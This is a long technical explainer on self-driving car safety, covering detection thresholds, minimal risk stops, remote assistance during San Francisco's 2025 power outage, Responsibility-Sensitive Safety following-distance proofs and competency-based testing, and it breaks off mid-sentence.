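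None of these scores measures danger directly. A new advertisement on the side of a bus may score high even though the car doesn't need to respond to it. A construction worker holding a stop sign may score low because people, poles and signs are all familiar, yet the combination changes what the car should do. A score based on a single moment also ignores useful history. In the Tempe crash, for example, the system repeatedly changed how it classified the woman, which was a reason for caution.

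### The cost of false alarms and misses

Researchers often report a detector's false-alarm rate at the threshold where it catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. On the road, the share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare unfamiliar situations are. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars drove over four million miles a week. If each tenth of a mile counts as one situation, and one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a fleet driving four million miles would meet 40 million situations a week, including 4,000 unfamiliar ones. The table shows how an imaginary detector might perform at three thresholds.

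| | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations detected | 80 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Misses per week | 800 | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms per week | 40,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| False alarms per ride | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.4 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.1 percent |

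At the middle threshold, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector correctly recognizes 99 percent of familiar situations. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, handling them takes 20 people working around the clock at the middle threshold and about 200 at the low one. If the car stops at each alarm instead, the middle threshold causes one needless stop per ride, which the traffic behind has to react to. Developers therefore have good reason to raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar situations. Uber made a similar trade-off when it held back braking for one second.

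The detection rate also does not show which situations the detector misses. Suppose that, without an alarm, the vehicle would drive safely in 3,600 of the 4,000 unfamiliar situations and dangerously in the other 400. If all 200 misses are among those 400, the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar situations but only half of the dangerous ones.

Misses could well be concentrated in this way because, according to Koopman, machine-learned systems tend to be overconfident in edge cases. He considers the problem far from solved despite research on it. A vehicle that is wrong but highly confident does not slow down, stop or ask for help as an uncertain one can, so safeguards that depend on an alarm remain unused. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May 2026, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance and that the car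 sped up.

### Stopping without creating a new danger

When a vehicle detects a problem it cannot handle, it should seek a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place, that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip should not continue. Under SAE J3016, a system is Level 4 only if it can reach this state without a person's help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered its request for help. Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox also told him that their vehicles can pull over without a connection to remote staff.

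The safety of a stop depends on where it happens. A car that stops on a quiet street may only delay the people behind it, but in a freeway lane another vehicle could hit it at 65 mph. In an intersection it may block an ambulance. San Diego's public transport agency protested Waymo's latest expansion partly because stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission did not consider this a valid ground for protest, because the DMV is responsible for judging whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

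Moving out of the way can be dangerous too. Waymo told Markey that its cars pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. After a minor bump this clears the lane, but the Cruise car in San Francisco was attempting the same manoeuvre when it dragged a pedestrian. The right response depends on what the car has hit and where that person or object is now. The perception system has to determine this even though the crash may have damaged a sensor or left somebody out of view.

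In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has spent four years arguing for a "floor" in the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition, a minimum that a state must meet to count as one. He did not know what Waymo's system did while it waited for remote help. He thinks the system would qualify as Level 4 if it kept moving safely or reached a minimal risk condition during the wait, but he treats a car that simply pauses in traffic as a different case. Without a floor, a company could call almost any stop a minimal risk condition, and a safety case could then rely on a fallback that leaves the car in a live lane.

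Some companies have tools for moving a car that has stopped in a bad place. If a Waymo car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph until it is out of traffic. At that speed, the car takes about 17 seconds to travel 15 metres. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph.

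Federal regulators are now concerned about stopped autonomous cars. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the US Department of Transportation's warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

### Koopman's four requirements for remote help

Remote assistants are people in an operations centre who answer a vehicle's queries or suggest a path around an obstacle. Outside tightly constrained conditions, Koopman does not think robotaxis are currently viable without them. He argues that this arrangement is safe only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help, and the assistant understands the scene and has enough time and authority to solve the problem. The company also has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training, monitoring and other safeguards, because the vehicle may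 be unable to correct them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether vehicles ask for help at the right times. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. In its reply, Waymo called the figure a trade secret but wrote that its cars sometimes ask even when they could proceed confidently, that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A falling rate may mean that the system can handle more situations alone, but the rate would also fall if the system became more confident without becoming more accurate. To tell which happened, a developer would need to review drives in which the car did not ask and count how often it should have.

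Waymo has disclosed more about its staffing. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its assistants were in the United States and half in the Philippines, and a US-based team dealt with collisions and other complex events. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 in an average hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. That looks like ample capacity for normal operation if requests arrive evenly and any assistant can answer any request. The second condition may not hold, because Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request.

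A remote assistant needs longer to understand a scene than the vehicle needs to transmit it. May Mobility reported a typical one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Waymo a median of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant. The worst delays disclosed were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Markey's office considers such delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, in which the vehicle continues to drive itself.

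The assistant's thinking time probably matters more. At 30 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds but 134 metres in ten seconds. Waymo says its requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, but these include simple checks, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Koopman expects assistants to need tens of seconds or longer for complex situations. They may have to check earlier footage to see whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

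Remote assistants at Waymo and Aurora can only advise, and the vehicle decides how to carry out the advice. Remote help therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision, so the vehicle's own system has to react. Waymo acknowledges that its requests for help are not meant to prevent such collisions.

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible when the vehicle's own sensors can detect the problem. Waymo gave the example of a car that waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. But when a car requests help because it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office cites the school-bus incident in which, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car acted on an assistant's wrong information.

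Waymo withdraws a remote assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, requires retraining, and recertifies all its assistants every six months. In 2025, an independent audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, found that Waymo's practices followed an industry guideline. These practices are sensible ways to reduce errors, but they do not measure how many errors remain. Waymo declined, citing confidentiality, to describe crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part.

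More requests also give assistants more chances to make mistakes. In the worked example, the middle threshold produces about 404,000 alarms a week. If every alarm became a request and assistants answered one in 1,000 wrongly, they would make about 400 errors a week, twice the number of unfamiliar situations the detector misses. Nearly all of these errors would be in situations the car could have handled alone. Many might do no harm, but asking for help more often does not necessarily make a car safer.

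### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. A Waymo director told city supervisors, at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that the cars coped well at first but that the requests increasingly overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening.

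*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Video played at a hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and that emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes at least once. Waymo had earlier told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). During the outage, the company paused service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park.

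A better list of perception failures would probably not have prevented this. The cars could recognise a dark signal and had a rule for crossing the intersection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped and requested help, as robotaxis generally do when uncertain, but the company could not answer all the requests in time.

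The dark signals alone do not seem numerous enough to explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had prompted one request, spread over eight hours, assistants would have received about 15 requests a minute. Seventy assistants spending 30 seconds on each request could answer 140 a minute. Fewer assistants may have been on duty in December, or only some may have had the right certification. The requests may also have come in bursts or taken much longer than usual to answer.

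A small shortage of remote assistants is enough to cause long delays. If ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The stopped cars also add to the congestion, which may trigger requests from other cars. Staffing plans based on average demand do not allow for this because they treat requests from different cars as independent, whereas a power cut makes many cars uncertain at the same time.

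After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces requests for remote help, but it may also remove a check where it is still useful. Police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections that day, and the later recall over hand signals showed that Waymo's cars could mishandle this. To show that the change made the fleet safer overall, Waymo would have to count wrong decisions at dark intersections as well as stalled cars.

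The city and the company agree that they rely too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. California's new rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Koopman wants companies to have enough assistants available for a surge and to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes. An opinion piece in Streetsblog USA argues that the federal performance standards being developed should require manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops. For a citywide power cut, the demonstration would have to include the whole fleet and its assistants, because one car at one dark intersection usually has no difficulty.

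## Rules of motion that guarantee a safe distance

A rule of motion still applies when a detector of unfamiliar situations fails to raise an alarm, because the vehicle keeps the same margins whether or not anything seems wrong. If it always leaves enough room to stop behind the car ahead, it will not hit that car from behind, whatever makes that car stop suddenly.

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it partly as an alternative to testing against a list of scenarios. They object that developers can end up tuning a system to the listed scenarios, and that passing them is weak evidence that the system will handle similar ones. They start from the duty in tort law to take reasonable care not to harm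 others, and express five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as given, not taken, should be careful where visibility is limited, and should avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

### Deriving the following distance

Suppose two cars are driving at 20 metres per second (45 mph), one behind the other, and the front car suddenly brakes. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up at 2 m/s² during its half-second response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

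The front car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The rear car covers 10.25 metres during its response time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop. It travels 65.4 metres in total, so it must start at least 40.4 metres behind. In general, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is its minimum braking rate afterwards, and *B* is the front car's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

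The safe distance depends heavily on the braking assumptions. The table shows the distance under different assumptions, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s. The last column shows how many five-metre cars could pass a point in one lane per hour if they all kept exactly this distance.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Rear car can brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 4,040 |
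| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Slippery road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m | 950 |
| Only the rear car is on the slippery part | 95.5 m | 720 |

Cars following 1.5 seconds apart at this speed would have 30-metre gaps between them, and about 2,060 could pass per hour. The unchanged RSS example gives the lane about 23 percent less capacity than this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that human drivers on highways often leave much less than 1.5 seconds.

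A developer could regain the lost capacity by assuming better brakes, and no crash would reveal the mistake until a car ahead stopped hard. This is one reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes choosing them as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness.

The required distance also grows with response time, by about 3.2 metres for each extra tenth of a second when the response time is around half a second. Any network delay would therefore lengthen the distance for vehicles that do part of their computing elsewhere. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) is about such vehicles.

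### Why the guarantee lasts

A car that is safe now might still drive into a position ten seconds later where it has no safe move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this cannot happen, because each safe moment is followed by another.

The car starts at a safe distance, and it cannot collide with the car ahead unless that distance first becomes unsafe. When it does, the car must follow what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate no faster than the assumed limit during the response time, and must then brake at least as hard as the rate used in the formula. The formula leaves just enough room for this, so the car either regains a safe distance or stops without touching the car ahead. It moves off again only when the distance is safe, and the same argument applies again. The planner never has to predict far ahead, because it needs to check only the current gap.

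The same reasoning works in heavy traffic because the car can treat each nearby vehicle separately. Each one limits the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit. This approach would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, since the car might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

RSS similarly defines a safe sideways distance for cars in neighbouring lanes. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the correct response depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began. A car that has come too close from behind must brake, while one that is drifting towards its neighbour must stop drifting.

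Researchers have checked parts of this argument by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying the rule for following another car do not collide. The researchers then turned the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and compared the model with simulated driving. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) uses the rules to judge simulated tests, requiring only the tested car to obey them and leaving the other cars as free as possible. Such work can find errors in the logic or the code, but it does not measure how many crashes the rules would prevent on real roads. The 2017 paper does not measure this either, since it contains proofs but no crash counts.

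### Crossing traffic and hidden road users

Where two routes cross, RSS gives one of them priority. A car on the minor road is at a safe distance if it can still stop before entering the junction, even after accelerating throughout its response time. The car on the main road can then drive normally. But a car with a green light must still brake for a vehicle already stuck in the junction when there is enough room.

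RSS applies the same scheme to pedestrians with different numbers. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, it assumes that a person standing in the road might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then take another half a second to stop. That person could move half a metre, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive as if the person will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible for the collision.

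RSS therefore guarantees only that a car obeying it will not be to blame for a crash, as RSS defines blame, but the car may still hit people. The top claim of a safety case is usually that there is no unreasonable risk, including the risk of harm that is somebody else's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions would happen if all road users followed the rules, but this does not help much on a street with children, who may not follow them.

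Hidden road users are even harder to allow for, because a car that assumed they could be moving at any speed could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore lets the car assume that they move at reasonable speeds, and in particular that a child will not dart out from behind a parked car. A child did so in the Santa Monica crash, when Waymo's car was travelling at 17 mph. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can go no faster than about 10 mph if it must be able to stop within 5 metres. Whether RSS would have required a lower speed in Santa Monica depends on the parameter values chosen for hidden children near a school.

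On highways, RSS lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is itself keeping a safe distance. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the car behind may be unable to avoid hitting the stationary one. RSS may then assign responsibility to neither of the colliding cars.

### Stating the assumptions

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 sets out which assumptions of this kind a developer has to consider. It covers common situations such as following another road user, driving beside one, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing an intersection with or without a blocked view (IEEE, 2022). For each situation, it lists the quantities that need a limit. A model of car-following must include a limit on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, and a model of pedestrians crossing must include limits on their speed and how quickly they can change direction.

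Choosing the values is a separate problem, for which IEEE later issued a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024. When the first standard appeared, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

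The research literature does not settle the values either. IEEE's review of 30 documents includes an average speed of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for pedestrians crossing illegally at intersections. It also includes a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. At these speeds, a pedestrian three metres from the car's path would reach it in 1.7, 0.65 or 0.24 seconds. Assuming the highest speed everywhere would nearly stop city traffic, but the average is too low to cover running children.

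The standard makes such choices visible, so a regulator can dispute them before a crash. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group behind the standard, says that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### How physics brings the edge cases back

The formula's braking values depend on road conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what happens when those conditions vary. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, supported the work and employed one of the three, so the criticism does not come from opponents of RSS.

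Braking depends on the patches of road under each car's tyres. A leading car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while its follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice. Turning uses grip that would otherwise be available for braking. A 10 percent descent reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which increases the safe distance in the example from 40.4 metres to 55.2. Brakes can overheat or get wet, and the car in front may have better brakes than its model suggests. It may also hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it.

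Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) when the front car's braking has no upper limit. The rear car needs 48.6 metres if it can brake at 1 g or more, but 727.2 metres if ice limits its braking to between 0.05 and 0.1 g. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be unusable on a dry summer day, so it has to determine the current conditions. To do that, it has to recognise black ice, spilled cargo or a wet brake disc, which are the same kind of edge cases that a list of perception failures has to cover.

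They also found a gap in the original formula, which compares only the cars' final positions. Suppose the rear car in the earlier example can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the rear car gains almost 1.9 metres on the front car in the first 1.25 seconds, so the two would collide if they started any closer than that. The original proof is not wrong, because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but anyone who used the formula without checking that condition could cause a crash.

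Their remedy is to divide the ODD into many small sets of conditions, called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry pavement and another icy hills. Engineers prove a safe distance for each, and the vehicle switches between them as conditions change. The vehicle can also act on clues, such as slowing down when a ball rolls into the street because a child may follow, or preparing for ice before a bridge when the weather is near freezing.

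Using micro-ODDs is a sensible way to avoid driving everywhere as if on ice. The safety proof then holds within each micro-ODD, but the vehicle may choose the wrong one. Designers can limit the number of micro-ODDs by having the vehicle treat all unusual conditions with the same great caution, instead of defining a separate one for every kind of spill. The vehicle must still detect that conditions are unusual.

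### What the rules need from perception

A distance rule works well despite some perception failures. It uses an object's position and speed, so a system that misclassifies a person in a yellow raincoat as a road sign may still stop if it correctly locates the "sign" in the road. The rule also relies less on prediction. For example, a margin based on the towed pickup's current position might have prevented Waymo's two collisions with it.

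The rules do not cover other failures from Waymo's recalls. A car can keep a safe distance from other road users and still enter floodwater, drive through a closed lane or illegally pass a school bus.

The proof's central weakness is that it holds only if the car perceives the road correctly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, notes that perception errors can make the values in the safety conditions wrong. If the car in the first example overestimates the distance to the stopped car ahead by 4 metres, it can hit that car at 5.7 m/s, or about 13 mph. If it fails to detect that car, the rule does not restrict it at all. In the Tempe crash, a rule of motion would have needed the woman's sideways speed, which Uber's software could not calculate once it had discarded her earlier positions.

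Small errors can matter as much as large ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. A 5-metre error in the vehicle's position is only about 3 percent of the distance, but a sideways error of that size can place a roadside vehicle in the car's lane. The car can drive on if the vehicle is on the roadside, but must start braking at 3 m/s² if it is in the lane. They therefore measure sideways position relative to the lane.

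### From the driving rule back to perception

One reply is to use the driving rule to determine how good perception must be. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that the requirements for each scenario include a detection range, limits on uncertainty and a time limit. RSS can supply some of these numbers. In the first example, the car needs 65.4 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, so it has to detect obstacles at least that far away. If the sensors deliver ten frames a second and the software needs five of them to confirm an object, perception alone uses up the half-second response time.

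*Zhuyi* (2022) estimates how often a vehicle must process its sensor data to remain safe, given how other road users are moving. It cites an earlier study in which ten frames a second were enough in the scenarios tested, with one camera setting. The cases that matter most here, which are perception errors, hidden areas and objects not yet detected, are left to future research.

Salay and colleagues worked through a complete example with a lidar-based object detector, in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h has to brake for a stationary car. Using physics and simulation, they found that failing to detect the stationary car becomes dangerous if it interrupts braking for about half a second, or five frames. The tracking software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

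The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 crowded ones. The calculation uses upper limits of 6.7 and 11 percent to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in an approach of up to 55 frames is no more than about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighting these two figures by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000.

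The final bound is a crash probability of 2.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for each tenth of a second. Assuming one such approach every 500 metres, that amounts to one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and almost 90 percent of it comes from crowded scenes, largely because there were so few crowded frames to test. Even so, the calculation links a detector's error rate to a crash rate and shows that more data on crowded scenes would tighten the bound most.

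The weak point, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge, is that the detector's misses are not independent from frame to frame when a car looks unusual. If the detector never recognises one stationary car in 1,000 because of its type, the miss rate per frame rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the autonomous vehicle then crashes once every 500 kilometres, ten times as often as the bound allows. Developers therefore still have to search for edge cases to find such cars.

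A related method doesn't require knowing how the planner works. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how *PURSS* (2020) uses RSS to derive the set of safe actions from what the system perceives and compares it with the set derived from a more accurate reference. An error is potentially dangerous if it makes an unsafe action appear safe. Missing a pedestrian ahead does this, unlike missing a parked car two streets away. The method assumes that the planner obeys RSS and that testers have a reliable reference, which is available on a test track but not during normal driving.

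### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Developers can also lengthen the safe distance when perception is uncertain. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) makes the margin large enough to keep the probability of needing a larger one below a chosen risk threshold.

For example, suppose errors in measured distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. To keep the chance of an inadequate margin below one in 1,000, the car has to add 6.2 metres to the 40.4. For one in a million, it has to add 9.5. The extra distance is modest, but the true risk will be higher if large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts.

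The method also works only for objects the car has detected. A missed pedestrian has no measured position to which the car could add a margin, and a system overconfident in its measurements would add too little. Koopman and colleagues avoid putting probabilities into the formula because they think doing so would lose much of the benefit of a proof. They prefer to confine the uncertainty to the choice of micro-ODD.

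### A simpler checker and the independence of sensors

A developer who cannot verify a large learned planner can have a small program check its output. IEEE gives the example of a monitor that checks that each planned trajectory respects the stated assumptions. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the checker rejects any trajectory that would bring the car too close to something. Koopman and colleagues see this as a way to keep a vehicle safe even when its other components have not been fully validated.

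The checker's simplicity is an advantage because engineers can inspect a short formula much more thoroughly than a neural network. But if the planner and the checker use the same list of detected objects, neither can account for a pedestrian missing from that list. The checker then protects against bad planning but not against perception failures. To protect against both, it needs a separate way of detecting objects that does not fail in the same situations as the planner's.

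Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on the same condition for their sensors. They want dangerous perception errors to occur less than once in a billion hours, which nobody could realistically demonstrate by driving. They therefore propose three subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability *p*, the chance that at least two miss it together is at most

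$$P(\text{miss})\le 3cp^2$$

The factor *c* measures how strongly the failures are linked and equals 1 if they are independent. The same bound holds for false alarms. With *c* = 1 and *p* = 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, the combined probability of either error is at most 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which meets the target. Developers would need on the order of 100,000 hours of data for each subsystem instead of a billion for the whole system.

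The argument for a small *c* is that physical differences between the sensors lead them to make different errors. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, and irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect ones that are not there.

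Other evidence makes it doubtful that different sensors fail independently. The laser scanner that Zendel and colleagues examined in the KITTI dataset shared many of the cameras' weaknesses. Training can also cause a camera network and a lidar network to fail together, even when the sensors' physical weaknesses differ. For example, both may miss a person lying in the road if neither has learned from examples of this.

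Even rare shared failures would invalidate the calculation. Suppose some condition makes two subsystems miss the same danger once in a million hours. That is 1,000 times the target rate, and it makes *c* about 10,000. Testers would have only about a 10 percent chance of encountering such a failure in 100,000 hours of recordings. If they examined each subsystem separately, as the paper proposes, they might record two ordinary misses and not notice that they happened at the same time. Recording the subsystems together and deliberately testing suspected shared causes can reveal some of these failures, but proving by driving alone that the rest are rare enough would again take about a billion hours.

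## Testing driving behaviour instead of perception

Rules of motion depend on the vehicle perceiving the road correctly, which developers cannot easily prove. Other methods test the driving itself. Testers treat the vehicle as a black box, put it in traffic, and record whether it yields, stops or hits something. This works even for an end-to-end model that has no list of detected objects to inspect. Testers can also catch failures of priority, such as a car that slows for a school bus and then drives past it.

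### From an ODD to a set of competencies

A behavioural competency is a driving ability stated as observable behaviour. Shinde and colleagues, of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, define it in steps. Steering left is a manoeuvre. Changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour, because it has a goal. It becomes a competency once engineers add conditions and a standard for success, such as rain, a speed of 105 km/h and a target gap of two seconds.

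They derive 21 competencies from the ODD, using the six-layer PEGASUS model. They first determine which layers matter most in each kind of place, then ask what a vehicle has to do there.

| Place | Main features | Competencies |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Regular lanes, traffic rules, other vehicles, high speeds | Obeying speed limits, following distance, emergency braking, lane keeping, response to cut-ins, lane changes, merging, response to emergency vehicles |
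| City | Intersections, traffic controls, pedestrians and mixed traffic | Traffic signals, stop signs, yielding, speed zones, avoiding people at crosswalks, protected turns, unprotected left turns, negotiating intersections |
| Hub, such as a freight depot | Site layout and rules, loading docks, digital bay assignments | Queueing, approach speed at the dock, alignment with the bay, staying within the site boundary, entering and docking |

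For each competency, engineers specify what triggers it, when it starts and ends, what the vehicle has to detect, how to measure success, and how conditions change the thresholds for success. Combining a competency with a set of conditions gives a family of test scenarios. In one example, a vehicle changes lanes on a three-lane highway on a rainy night while another vehicle cuts into the target lane with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. To pass, the tested vehicle must keep the time to collision above a minimum that is higher than in good weather. It must also limit its sideways acceleration and settle in the middle of the new lane within three seconds.

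A list of driving competencies is still an enumeration, but it is far shorter than a list of perception failures. It also stays the same when a model is retrained, because the vehicle still has to be able to do the same things.

The list can still have gaps. Shinde and colleagues call theirs illustrative and incomplete, and none of its 21 entries names flooded roads, stopped school buses, construction zones or police hand signals, all of which led to Waymo recalls. Engineers could cover construction zones by combining lane keeping with a temporary closure, but only if they thought of that combination. Even with only five settings for each of the six layers, the 21 competencies produce 328,125 scenario families.

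A vehicle can also pass separate tests of two abilities and still fail when it needs both at once. Separate tests of stopping for school buses and making way for priority vehicles might not have exposed the conflict behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Shinde and colleagues point to a related gap in the published literature, which has no formal specification of how a vehicle should move from one behaviour to another.

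### Known situations at several levels of risk

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a framework that independent testers could use without a developer's help. One of its two parts, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving-licence exam, with known situations at several levels of difficulty.

One of these situations is a car cutting in from the next lane. Testers cannot control the speed of a black-box vehicle, so they vary the other car's distance and relative speed when it starts to move over. If the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead while travelling 4 m/s slower, the tested vehicle has to brake at 4²/(2 × 10) = 0.8 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, ignoring its response time. With a gap of 3 metres, it has to brake at 2.7 m/s² or more.

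The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to determine which combinations occur and how hard people brake in response. A medium-risk case requires harder braking than drivers used in at least 90 percent of the recorded cut-ins, and a high-risk case requires harder braking than in 99 percent. The test leaves out trivial cases and those that no human driver could handle. It samples high-risk cases most densely and runs each case three times. A single collision means the vehicle lacks the competency.

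A vehicle that passes every case is credited with the competency at a stated confidence level, which was 95 percent in the Michigan tests. This figure depends on the assumption that a system that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. A pass on an easier case is taken to cover a wider range of similar cases. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The 95 percent therefore seems to describe how much of the situation the tests cover, not a measured probability that the vehicle is safe in it.

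### Adversarial traffic and the corrected crash rate

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, puts the vehicle in simulated traffic for whole trips. The other cars follow a model of human driving that includes errors. At any moment, a simulated driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted how often these errors occur until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data. Because of this tuning, the close match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks.

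Crashes occur only about once per 333,000 miles, so nearly all the simulated driving would be uneventful. The simulator therefore scores each possible action of each nearby car by multiplying the probability that a human driver would take it by the probability that it would cause a crash. It picks the car with the highest total score and makes that car's dangerous actions more likely, while the others drive normally.

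This produces far too many crashes, so the researchers correct the count by importance sampling. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely the same events would have been in ordinary traffic:

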